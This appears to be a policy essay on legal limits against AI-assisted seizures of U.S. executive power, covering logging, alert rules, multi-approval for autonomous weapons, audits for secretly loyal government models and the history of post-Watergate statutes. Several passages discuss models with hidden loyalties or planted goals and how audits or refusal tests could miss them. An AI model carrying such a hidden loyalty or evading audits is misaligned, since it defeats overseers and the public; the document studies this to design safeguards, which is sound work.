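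Forethought lists a set of rules that depend less on what an AI system understands. One would require agencies to log their use of AI and would make the logs federal records, which officials may not destroy without authority. A missing or altered log would prove a breach of the rule. The logs would also give investigators a record to examine, since contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data. The law would need a separate provision for the White House, because a different statute governs the records of the president and his closest staff.

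Forethought also proposes that AI systems automatically report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. "Suspicious" is too vague to enforce, and too many false alarms would lead the committee to ignore them. A narrower rule could list events that trigger an alert, such as someone switching off the logs or overriding a system's refusal. The logs would then show whether the alert was sent.

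The main proposal for weapons is that no one person should be able to use a large autonomous force alone. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. Officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large group of weapons could act together only after several officials had approved the order. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. If a weapon fired without the required signatures in its log, that would prove the breach.

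The military already has a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but it guards against a rogue officer, not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. A rule against coups would need at least one approver whom the president can't quickly replace, and the president would argue that this infringes on his power as commander in chief. Fast defensive systems would need an exception, because there is no time to collect approvals when a missile is incoming.

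A law capping the force that one person commands would have to specify how to measure force. A count of drones would leave out a single cyber agent that could disable a base, as well as delivery robots that someone could arm in an afternoon. Davidson and colleagues think a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended use. The right limit is also unclear, since very small forces have carried out coups. A geographic limit is simpler to state. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens domestically and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising. Forethought mentions geofencing, in which software stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area.

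Davidson and colleagues also want the military to buy from several independent AI suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal systems couldn't carry out a coup alone. Checking compliance would require looking at the Pentagon's contracts and at whose AI its suppliers use, because two robot makers that both rely on one company's models to design or run their machines count as a single supplier for this purpose. The requirement should be easy to pass, since the Trump administration also objects to dependence on single vendors. But a president with several suppliers can more easily drop the one whose AI refuses his orders, a drawback that supporters don't discuss much.

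The last proposal is a template for a government-run AI project. Forethought expects any such project to begin in a crisis, when officials will take whatever plan is ready. Its template would include a board with several stakeholders, outside audits, oversight that works for classified projects and an expiry date. Davidson and colleagues also suggest requiring the legislature to approve appointments and removals for the top posts, and letting several companies sell access to the project's models. The template would bind nobody until Congress adopted it, but it would take little work to write, and a bad plan adopted in a hurry might last for decades.

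### Looking for secret loyalties from outside the executive

The proposals so far mostly concern orders given openly. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, by the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, deals with loyalties hidden in the model. The foundation argues that all the bodies now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the government belong to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it favours the president.

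The executive can also influence developers through government contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The foundation thinks nobody would need to ask for a biased model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants.

It proposes a statute that would create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office or a similarly insulated body. The evaluator would have authority to test the models the government uses, including the ordinary commercial products that congressional offices rely on. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, because companies that already accept outside tests would attract attention if they stopped.

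The law would work only if it gave the evaluator deep access. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and auditors found it only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Davidson and colleagues would add the training code and its edit history, because a well-hidden loyalty probably needs unusual code. It would be easy to prove that a company had refused to hand these over, but an audit that found nothing would not rule out a hidden loyalty. The auditors in the experiment were looking for a goal that their colleagues had planted, and a chief executive with a team of AI engineers could hide one more carefully.

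A more modest safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a fingerprint of each model right after training and storing copies in several places. A bill could require suppliers to give the fingerprint to the evaluator, and require agencies to check the model against it regularly. These checks would detect later tampering but couldn't show that the original model was clean.

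### Open questions about AI in the executive branch

The 2026 agenda by O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter is broader and consists mainly of questions. Some concern what happens when government acts faster than courts can. A judge can normally stop an unlawful programme while a case proceeds, but an AI system might complete the programme before anyone sues. One question is whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders, congressional subpoenas or both. This mechanism would need strong protection, because anyone who forged a court order could shut down part of the government.

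It can also be hard to tell who controls an AI agent. People can usually confirm that a human officer works for the government, but an AI agent that hacks a rival politician might leave no sign of who sent it. Congress could require the government's AI agents to identify themselves, and to keep a sealed record when they work undercover. Without either, the victim wouldn't know whom to sue, which would undercut another of the agenda's ideas, a federal right to damages when government AI violates someone's rights.

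The authors also ask whether Congress should approve individual AI systems for particular functions, and how far it can use its control over purchasing to restrict the executive. Approving each system would give Congress a strong veto, but it would be very slow because agencies change models every few months, and members would mostly be voting on evidence the executive had prepared. Approving the functions AI may perform, such as choosing whom to prosecute, looks more practical because functions change less often than software.

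### A two-sentence ban on helping a coup

Forethought suggests, as a minimum, forbidding government AI to help undermine the constitutional order, and concedes that compliance would be hard to assess. In plain words, a ban might read:

> No person may use an AI system to help anyone seize or keep control of the United States government by unlawful means. No federal agency may deploy an AI system that would give such help if ordered to.

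The first sentence would fill a small gap. Seditious conspiracy, the federal crime closest to plotting a coup, requires at least two people. A lone plotter whose accomplices were all AI systems might escape that charge, though he could still face an insurrection charge.

A ban on using "unlawful means" to keep control of the government fails in the main case, where a president refuses to leave office. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home in circumstances that he largely judges for himself. He would call the deployment a response to rebellion, and his lawyers would agree. In a disputed election, each candidate would accuse the other of attempting a coup. Deleting "unlawful" would make the ban worse, because every re-election campaign is an attempt to keep control of the government.

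The word "help" is no easier to define. One agent could book the trucks for a coup, another could draft the broadcast and a third could list which officers live near the capital, without any of them having the whole plan. Davidson and colleagues note that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, and that some resembles lobbying. Adding "knowingly" to the law would protect a clerk who innocently asked for the trucks, but prosecutors would then have to prove what the organiser knew.

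The term "AI system" is too broad, since it could cover the navigation software in those trucks. The Fordham article's working definition, a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, is too narrow, as the article acknowledges. A plotter could avoid it by using several more specialized systems.

Compliance with the second sentence depends on what a system would do in a situation that has never happened. If a court read it strictly, every general-purpose model would breach it, because someone could probably trick any of them into helping. If a court read it loosely, an agency could comply by showing that its model refuses when a tester types "help me stage a coup".

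A rule is more usable if it regulates an observable act instead of an aim. One such rule would bar any autonomous weapon from operating inside the United States unless two officers in separate commands have signed a record that the Government Accountability Office can read. The Pentagon already has a definition of autonomous weapons, and the office could easily check for the signatures. But this rule would cover much less than one based on aim. It wouldn't apply to hacking, propaganda or a purge of the civil service, and a president with enough time could choose both officers.

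### What a drafter could write today

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What would prove a breach | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding only for law-following agents | Agencies | Deployment without a passing result | A reliable test |
| Logging AI use | Agencies and the White House | A missing or altered log | Nothing technical |
| Automatic alerts | Agencies | A listed event with no alert | A way to detect plots that avoid the listed events |
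| Several approvals for force | Commanders, including the president | Action without the signatures | Nothing technical; the constitutional dispute is serious |
| Cap on force per commander | Defense Department | A commander over the limit | A sound unit and number |
| Several AI suppliers | Defense Department | Contracts that lead back to one developer | Nothing technical |
| Outside audits for secret loyalties | Suppliers and agencies | Refused access, or a hidden loyalty | A method that finds loyalties their makers hid well |
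| General ban on AI help with a coup | Everyone | Help with an "unlawful" seizure of power | Workable definitions and a test |

Congress can include rules that have no test yet, but it has to decide what happens until one exists. If a duty begins only when an executive agency approves a test, a hostile president can postpone it indefinitely by approving none. Congress could instead bar agencies, from a fixed date, from using AI agents for arrests, prosecutions or domestic surveillance unless the agents have passed the test. That would give the president a reason to want the test finished, but it would also give his allies in Congress a reason to demand a waiver.

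## Why would people in power vote to limit themselves?

Any law against AI-enabled seizures of power needs votes from people who hold power or hope to. The leading explanation of why such people sometimes agree to limits is political insurance, the theory that rulers accept limits when they expect to lose office and want protection from their successors. Scholars developed it to explain why governments set up independent courts that can strike down the government's own acts. A limit on a president's use of AI involves the same trade-off, because the governing party gives up some power now for protection it may need later.

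### The insurance bargain

Ramseyer (1994) argued in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* that politicians want independent courts when they expect elections to continue but doubt that they will keep winning them. Otherwise, they prefer judges they can control.

*Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg, 2002) expresses this as an inequality. People drafting a constitution will let courts review laws if the probability of losing an election, multiplied by the average harm they would suffer from losing it, is greater than the harm from having judges who may rule against them. The harm from having judges is smaller if the drafters expect the judges to share their views. Even incomplete protection can be worthwhile, because a court of a dozen people is cheap compared with, say, a second legislative chamber.

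An older theory held that independent courts help politicians make lasting promises. Ginsburg points out that this theory and the insurance theory make opposite predictions about countries with a dominant party. If courts exist to make promises credible, such a country should have strong ones, since the smaller parties won't trust the constitution otherwise. If courts are insurance against losing power, the dominant party should choose weak ones, because it expects to govern.

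Limits also have to survive after they pass. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argues that rival parties can use a court to enforce mutual restraint, but only if elections are competitive, the court's rulings are moderate, and the parties dislike risk and care about the future. A party that thinks only about this year has no reason to accept a ruling against it.

*The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) distinguishes three things that rulers use constitutions to protect in case they lose office: their chance of returning to power, their policies and their own safety. A legal limit on AI could protect more than one of these. For example, a ban on using AI to search opponents' records for possible crimes would protect a former president as well as his party.

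### How Mexico's ruling party insured itself

In December 1994, Mexico's new president, Ernesto Zedillo, proposed a court that could annul his own party's laws. His Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed since 1929, and the Supreme Court had rarely blocked a president on anything important. Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* attributes the proposal to the party's shrinking prospects. The PRI's official share of the presidential vote had fallen from 93.6% in 1976 to 48.7% in 1994, and opposition parties were winning governorships and seats in state legislatures.

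Zedillo's reform replaced all 26 justices with a court of 11, and nominees needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The court could annul a law at the request of a third of the members of the legislature that had passed it. It could also settle disputes between branches and levels of government.

The PRI limited how much the reform would constrain it. Eight of the 11 justices had to agree before the court could annul a law, so a law could stay in force even if seven thought it unconstitutional. Legislators had only 30 days after a law's publication to challenge it, which protected nearly everything the PRI had passed in its decades of dominance. The court could not review election laws until a further reform in 1996.

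The PRI lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the lower house, so it had to bargain with the conservative National Action Party (PAN). Zedillo wanted a challenge to require signatures from 45% of a legislature's members. The PAN got this down to 33%, a share of seats it already held in many northern states. It also obtained the post of attorney general and a court on which at least four justices sympathised with it. The left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) opposed the reform as too weak.

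The court soon ruled against the PRI. In 1998 all 11 justices struck down a Quintana Roo election law that would have given the largest party a majority of seats. The PRI had expected to win that majority with less than 40% of the vote. In 2000 the court ordered Zedillo to give Congress bank records about alleged illegal financing of PRI campaigns, including his own, and he complied. The PRI lost the presidency that year, and it could then use the court against the new president. When President Vicente Fox of the PAN issued a decree opening electricity supply to private companies, legislators from the PRI and the PRD challenged it, and in 2002 the court annulled it by eight votes to three.

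Insurance against losing power may not have been the PRI's only motive. Zedillo's faction accepted that the party might lose power, but hardliners did not. Oseguera (2009), in *Judicial Reform in Mexico*, asks whether the party was really seeking legitimacy. The reform's design supports the insurance explanation, because the court's rulings had their widest effect when a higher level of government challenged a lower one, and the PRI still held the presidency while it was losing states and cities.

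The policy lasted about 30 years. In 2024, after a landslide win, the Morena party and its allies amended the constitution so that voters would elect all the country's judges. Seven of the 11 justices were ready to annul parts of the amendment, one short of the eight that the PRI's rule required. The president who signed the amendment, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had taken Fox to the court over daylight saving time in 2001, when López Obrador was mayor of Mexico City. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes similar pressure in several established democracies, where institutions opposed to a court's rulings have tried to limit its independence and have sometimes succeeded.

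Politicians can pass a reform and then delay putting it into effect. Finkel's *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s* found that the ruling Peronists agreed to strengthen the courts in 1994 but held back the legislation needed to do it until they expected to lose power. An AI statute that leaves its main duties to a later law could stall in the same way.

### A simple model

In a hypothetical model, a party expects to hold office with probability p. Unchecked power brings a benefit of B to whoever holds office and a loss of L to whoever does not. If Congress passes limits, both amounts fall to zero.

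Without limits, the party gains B with probability p and otherwise loses L, so its expected value is pB − (1−p)L. It votes for limits if this is negative, which happens when p < L/(L+B).

Suppose that facing an unchecked opponent hurts a party three times as much as holding unchecked power helps it, so that L = 3B. The threshold is then 0.75, and a party votes for limits if its chance of office is lower. Without limits, a party with an even chance expects 0.5B − 1.5B = −B, so it votes for limits. A party with a 90% chance expects 0.9B − 0.3B = 0.6B and votes against. A party with a 70% chance would still vote for limits, even though it expects to win.

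The president and his party's legislators can reach different answers, because a senator doesn't command the agencies and gains less from their power. If B is a third as large for the senator and L is the same, the senator's threshold rises to 0.9. This higher threshold is the best reason to hope for votes from the president's own party. But the model leaves out what a president can do to senators who oppose him, such as backing a rival in their next primary.

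It also leaves out the useful things that a limit would prevent. Ginsburg's inequality includes this loss, and Stephenson's condition about moderate rulings is similar. A narrow AI law should therefore attract more votes than a broad one, even among people who agree about the danger.

The United States has met the competition condition for years. The presidency changed parties in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, so neither party has had much reason to think p was far above one half. Yet Congress has passed few new limits on presidents in that time, so even odds are not enough on their own to produce a law. Perhaps most members didn't think L was large, or cared more about the next primary than about who would be president in eight years.

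### What the cross-national tests found

Ginsburg tested the theory on 18 post-communist countries that adopted constitutional courts after 1989. He compared the largest legislative party's lead over the second largest with the design of the court. Where the lead was larger, courts tended to have fewer judges, shorter terms and less access for citizens. Only the results for the number of judges and for a combined index were statistically significant.

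Ginsburg's test is small and its measure is rough. He mostly had to use the first election after the constitution, because the election before it often had only one party. A court's design on paper can also be misleading. Belarus fit the theory, with almost no gap between its leading parties and a court of 11 judges serving 11-year terms, but President Alexander Lukashenko brought the court under his control in 1996.

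A much larger study supports the theory's account of how limits get adopted. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011, comparing each country with its own past and allowing for countries influencing one another. They found that domestic electoral politics drove adoption, but found no general evidence that the spread of ideas, federalism or international norms did.

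Epperly and Zeng, in *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance* (2024), studied how independent courts were in practice in 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006. They argue that earlier work considered only the chance of losing office and ignored how much losing would hurt, which is L in the model. They therefore combined electoral competition with the share of a country's post-war leaders who faced prison, exile or a violent death after leaving office. Courts were more independent where this combined measure was higher. Moving from its lower quartile to its upper quartile was associated with a rise in judicial independence of about one standard deviation.

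Independent courts might affect how former leaders are treated, so Epperly and Zeng also used oil production, foreign aid and the fate of leaders in neighbouring countries to predict the demand for insurance, and the result held. Oil wealth could influence courts in other ways, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *The 'Case' for Independent Courts* (Davis 2025) extends the argument to autocracies, where rulers at greater risk of losing office may tolerate independent courts as protection against reprisals.

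The pattern could also arise without politicians trying to protect themselves against losing power. Boston et al. argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that ineffective legislatures leave policy gaps for judges to fill and are too weak to check them. If they are right, political deadlock can make courts powerful without anyone intending it. Deadlock would not produce an AI statute, though, because Congress has to pass one.

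### When competition makes things worse

The most important contrary evidence comes from Popova's *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, which finds that courts were less independent in Ukraine than in Russia, even though Ukraine had more political competition.

In her chapter *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts*, Popova studied disputes over who could stand for parliament in Ukraine in 2002 and in Russia in 2003. The two countries had similar election laws, and both let courts remove candidates who broke them, for instance by using government offices and staff in a campaign. At least 134 candidates in Ukraine and 118 in Russia went to court. Popova also used data on the roughly 6,100 candidates who ran in single-member districts to account for which candidates ended up in court.

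Journalists and opponents had documented widespread abuse of state resources by pro-government candidates, so those candidates should have lost in court more often if the courts had been independent. They didn't, and the bias towards them was larger in Ukraine, where the race was closer.

Popova argues that competition makes obedient courts more valuable to a government in trouble and increases the number of cases it cares about, without giving it more reason not to interfere. In *Judges and Politicians* she limits this argument to regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated autocracies. Her evidence comes from one election in each of two countries, and mostly from lower courts. Ukraine's Supreme Court did cancel a fraudulent presidential runoff in 2004, but only amid huge street protests.

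The two sets of findings are consistent if a government's chance of winning, p, depends on the courts. A government accepts limits on its power as insurance against losing when it can't change its chances, but it would rather pressure judges if doing so would improve them.

### How AI changes each term

AI probably increases both B and L. Only their ratio matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. In the example, tripling B alone lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, and tripling L alone raises it to 0.9. Warnings that AI will make presidents more powerful are therefore not enough to win votes for limits, because they also make the power more attractive. Advocates who want votes from the governing party should talk mainly about what its opponents could do with the same systems.

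The larger change is to p, a party's chance of holding office, which the model has so far assumed is the same with or without limits. Unchecked AI could break that assumption by helping a government monitor its opponents, enforce neglected laws against them or send voters tailored propaganda. A party would then have to compare the threshold with its chance of office *without* limits.

Suppose that L = 3B and that the race would otherwise be even, but unchecked AI raises the governing party's chance to 80%.

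| Party | Chance of office without limits | Expected value without limits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party, if AI doesn't affect the race | 50% | −B | For limits |
| Governing party, if AI tilts the race | 80% | +0.2B | Against |
| Opposition, if AI tilts the race | 20% | −2.2B | For limits |

In an even race, both parties would vote for the law. Once AI can tilt the race in the governing party's favor, that party opposes the law and the opposition wants it more. The table understates the problem because it leaves out the value of ordinary office, which the governing party would hold more often.

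A governing party that doubts AI will tilt the next election in its favor may still want limits as insurance against losing, so limits should be easier to pass before AI can tilt elections. But Finkel argues that a ruling party postpones reform until close to the time when it might need the protection, which suggests that parties will wait anyway. Mexico's ruling party was able to wait, but a party that waits until it is losing to an opponent with unchecked AI may not get another vote.

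Some people in the AI industry have bargained over a similar problem. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to their co-founder Elon Musk in 2017 to oppose a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. They objected before the company had much power to fight over. They also stood to lose control themselves, so the episode is better evidence that people fear someone else taking control than that they will give up their own chance to take it.

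### Insurance or self-preservation?

In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa, Ran Hirschl argues that once established elites could no longer reliably outvote their challengers, they moved important decisions to courts whose judges shared their outlook. He calls this hegemonic preservation. South Africa's white minority government, for example, became interested in a bill of rights only as majority rule approached.

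A party that limits its power as insurance against losing office wants impartial courts, since it doesn't know whether it will be in government or opposition, while the elites Hirschl describes want courts that favor them. In practice the two motives are hard to separate. Ginsburg treats Israel as a case of insurance, but he also writes that its 1992 laws on basic rights helped to protect the values of a secular elite that was losing influence. France is a clearer case of insurance. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who led a small party, gave minority groups in parliament the right to challenge laws before the constitutional council, and any party that loses an election can use it.

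On Hirschl's account, if the Democrats use their new majorities to propose an oversight body full of people they trust, Republicans will see it as an attempt to keep control after the Democrats next lose. A rule like the French or Mexican one would be easier to accept. For example, Congress could let a third of either chamber demand an agency's AI logs, so that whichever party was in the minority could use the power.

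### Limits that begin with a later president

Legislators can also create uncertainty on purpose. In "Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law" (2001), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule examines rules that keep decision-makers from knowing whether they will gain or lose by a decision. One way to do this is to delay when a decision takes effect. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election, so members vote on a salary that someone else may receive.

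The Twenty-second Amendment, which stops anyone from being elected president more than twice, exempted whoever was president when Congress proposed it. Republicans supported it without dissent in 1947, when they had just won both chambers of Congress after Franklin Roosevelt's four presidential victories. Because of the exemption, Harry Truman, a Democrat, could legally have run again in 1952. The first president the amendment barred from running again was Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican.

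The exemption made the amendment look less like an attack on Truman, but it may not have decided the result. Presidents have no formal role in amending the Constitution, so Congress didn't need his consent. A statute normally needs the president's signature, so exempting the sitting president from one should matter more.

An AI law could pass in 2027 and take effect on 20 January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. It would never apply to President Trump, because the Twenty-second Amendment bars him from being elected again. Legislators in both parties would be voting without knowing which president the law would limit.

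In the model, delaying a law's start could change votes. Suppose that L is only 1.5B and that the president's party has an even chance of winning in 2028. A law that starts at once takes away two years of power that the party already holds, worth 0.5B. Over the next term, unchecked power has an expected value of 0.5B − 0.75B = −0.25B. The party would therefore give up a total of 0.25B, so it votes against the law. If the law starts in 2029, only the −0.25B counts, so the party votes for it.

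The delay has a serious drawback, because a president who planned to stay past the end of his term could use AI to do so until the law took effect. The argument also fails if two years without limits would let the governing party tilt the 2028 election, because its odds would then no longer be even. The party that won in November 2028 would also have about ten weeks to try to repeal the law before it took effect, although the filibuster would make that difficult.

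Congress could reduce the risk by delaying only the law's bans until 2029 and requiring logs of how agencies use AI immediately. The logs could stay sealed until the new term, which would burden an honest president very little. A president who objected even to sealed logs would give the other party a reason to insist on them.

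## Do scandals lead to lasting limits on the executive?

Electoral competition alone has produced few limits on American presidents. Between 1973 and 1978, however, Congress passed seven major ones, two over a veto, in response to two scandals. Watergate began in 1972, when men working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices, and it ended with Nixon's resignation in August 1974. That December, the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans at home. The resulting laws are the closest precedent for legislating after an AI scandal. Their later history is mixed, and in 2026 the Trump administration disputed or sidestepped three of them.

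### How the scandals became statutes

Some of the bills were older than the scandals. The Senate passed a war powers bill in 1972 because of Vietnam. The House passed its own version in July 1973 with 59% of the vote, and a compromise on 12 October with 66%, two votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Saturday Night Massacre came eight days later. Nixon vetoed the bill on 24 October, and on 7 November the House overrode him by 284 votes to 135, four more than needed. The Senate also overrode him, by 75 to 18. Watergate probably supplied the extra votes needed in the House, though more members voted the second time, and some who thought the bill gave presidents too much freedom voted for it to defeat Nixon.

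The War Powers Resolution requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress has authorised it.

Nixon had also refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold funds for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel them. If Congress doesn't agree, he has to release the money. Only six members of Congress voted against the final bill, and Nixon signed it four weeks before he resigned.

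Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, vetoed amendments to the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law that lets anyone request government records. The amendments allowed judges to inspect classified documents in private and release any that officials had wrongly classified. Congress overrode Ford in November 1974 and passed the Privacy Act a month later.

In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. The National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams from three telegraph companies, and the FBI had run covert campaigns to disrupt political groups. The abuses had gone on for decades under presidents of both parties, so neither party could treat the inquiry purely as an attack on its own side.

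The main result was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which requires officials to get an order from a secret court before they wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Church had also co-chaired a committee that counted 470 laws giving presidents extra powers in an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. In 1978, one law put inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs, in 12 agencies, and another made presidential records public property. An eighth law, on independent counsels, lapsed in 1999.

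The records law grew out of a deal Nixon made after resigning, which would have let him eventually destroy his White House tapes. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) recounts how Congress cancelled the deal with a law covering only Nixon's papers, then wrote a general rule for his successors.

Democrats controlled both chambers throughout these years, and after the 1974 midterms they held two-thirds of the House. Nixon's approval rating fell from about two-thirds in January 1973 to about a quarter by the time he resigned. Neither fact explains the three laws of 1978, because President Carter was a Democrat and signed them while his own party controlled Congress. The laws responded mainly to what earlier presidents had done, so they implied no wrongdoing by Carter.

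Forethought cites FISA when it argues that advocates should have AI proposals ready for the next scandal. The war powers bill is a better example, since it was already in Congress when Nixon's support collapsed. FISA took almost four years from the first newspaper report to Carter's signature.

### The ruling that turned the votes around

Several of these laws gave presidents a power, or recognised one, and let Congress end its use by a vote the president couldn't veto. The Supreme Court ruled this method unconstitutional in INS v. Chadha (1983). Immigration officials had agreed to let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country, and the House alone voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

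Before the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in INS v. Chadha, a majority of each house of Congress could end a national emergency without the president's consent. Congress rewrote the emergencies law in 1985 to comply with the ruling, and the president can now veto a vote to end an emergency, which then continues unless Congress overrides the veto. Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall. Congress voted twice that year to end it, but he vetoed both measures and both overrides failed.

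The ruling also undercut the War Powers Resolution, which required presidents to withdraw forces if both chambers passed a concurrent resolution, a measure the president cannot veto. No court has ruled on that provision, but Anderson (2026) reports in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that most lawyers consider it unconstitutional. In 1983 Congress created a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of law. Senators cannot filibuster resolutions under this procedure, but the president can veto them, and Congress has not overridden a war powers veto since.

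In one case Chadha worked against the president. The impoundment law had allowed him to delay spending unless either chamber objected. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down both powers, ruling that Congress would not have granted the power to delay without the power to object. An AI law could state explicitly that if a court strikes down a limit on a power, the power lapses too.

| Law | How it passed | What weakened it | Position in late 2026 |
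|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | November 1973, over Nixon's veto (284–135, 75–18) | Chadha; presidents' narrow reading of "hostilities" | The Iran war continued past the 60-day limit |
| Impoundment Control Act | July 1974, with Nixon's signature (401–6, 75–0) | Doubt over who can sue | The administration withheld expiring funds in 2025 and 2026 |
| Freedom of information amendments | November 1974, over Ford's veto (371–31, 65–27) | Delay; judges' deference on secrets | In use, slowly; requesters often sue |
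| National Emergencies Act | September 1976, with Ford's signature (388–5 in the House) | Chadha; Congress rarely holds the reviews it requires | More than 40 emergencies in force |
| FISA | October 1978, with Carter's signature (95–1 in the Senate) | Secret evasion after 2001; looser rules since 2008 | The court still issues wiretap orders |
| Inspector General Act | October 1978, with Carter's signature (388–6 in the House) | Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 | The offices remain |
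| Presidential Records Act | November 1978, with Carter's signature | Little check on a sitting president; a 2026 Justice Department opinion | A trial judge ordered compliance; the government appealed |

### Iran, foreign aid and the president's papers

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 1 May, the administration told Congress that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, although a naval blockade continued. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarises a discussion in which Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, found this claim implausible. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire, so in her view the 60-day count had never stopped.

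In June 2026 both chambers passed a concurrent resolution telling Trump to withdraw forces from the Iran war. The Senate vote was 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favour (NPR, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026). The resolution would have been binding before Chadha, but a White House official dismissed it as having no legal force, and the war went on.

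Anderson argues that such votes still matter in law. Presidents defend their power to use force partly by pointing out that Congress has long tolerated it, and a recorded majority against a war weakens that defence. Such a vote may also make judges more willing to hear a case, though the Brookings speakers thought that individual legislators almost certainly couldn't bring one. They considered service members the strongest plaintiffs.

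In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress's time to consider the request ran out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers this manoeuvre, called a "pocket rescission", illegal. The White House budget office defends it by pointing out that the Impoundment Control Act expressly stops presidents from carrying delayed spending past the end of the year, but has no such wording in its passage on cancellations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*, GAO replies that this reading would let a president repeal a spending law by himself, much like the line-item veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1998.

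Aid groups sued, and a judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion in foreign aid. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority thought at that early stage that the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the groups' claims. The administration had argued that only the head of GAO may enforce the act in court, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid*. The head of GAO has sued only once, in 1975. Congress passed the act to stop presidents from withholding money, but here it became an obstacle to the groups trying to get that money released.

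A year later Trump sent Congress another late request, covering $810 million, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). One day before the funds expired, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* repeated that he could not hold them past their expiry.

The records dispute began on 1 April 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and told the president he need not comply. It reasoned that Congress had left presidents' papers alone until the 1970s because it had no power over them. The Congressional Research Service finds two main weaknesses in this argument. The Supreme Court upheld the law on Nixon's papers in 1977, and the office didn't address the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for federal property.

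Historians and watchdog groups won a court order requiring compliance. American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' argument for upholding it. At the October hearing, the appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer to name any limit on the president's authority over his papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

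Even if the act survives, a president controls his own records while he is in office, and a federal appeals court held in 1991 that judges couldn't review his everyday compliance with the act. If Congress used the act to make the White House keep logs of its AI use, that requirement would have the same two problems.

### What the lasting laws had in common

The freedom of information amendments have held up best. Anyone can request a record and sue if an agency refuses, so enforcement doesn't depend on a prosecutor or a new majority in Congress. Businesses, journalists and campaigners across the political spectrum use the law, and they pressed Congress to strengthen it in 1996, 2007 and 2016. The law still has serious limits. Agencies have a backlog of more than 200,000 requests, judges seldom overrule a claim of secrecy, and the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the law doesn't cover the president's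 closest advisers.

FISA lasted partly because it benefits the people it restricts. A court order protects a phone company from lawsuits and makes it easier for prosecutors to use the evidence. The law also helped the phone company Qwest refuse when the NSA asked for customers' call records without a court order after the attacks of September 2001. Other companies cooperated, however, and in 2008 Congress gave them immunity, which ended outside enforcement, and legalised much of the wiretapping that President George W. Bush had secretly ordered without court approval.

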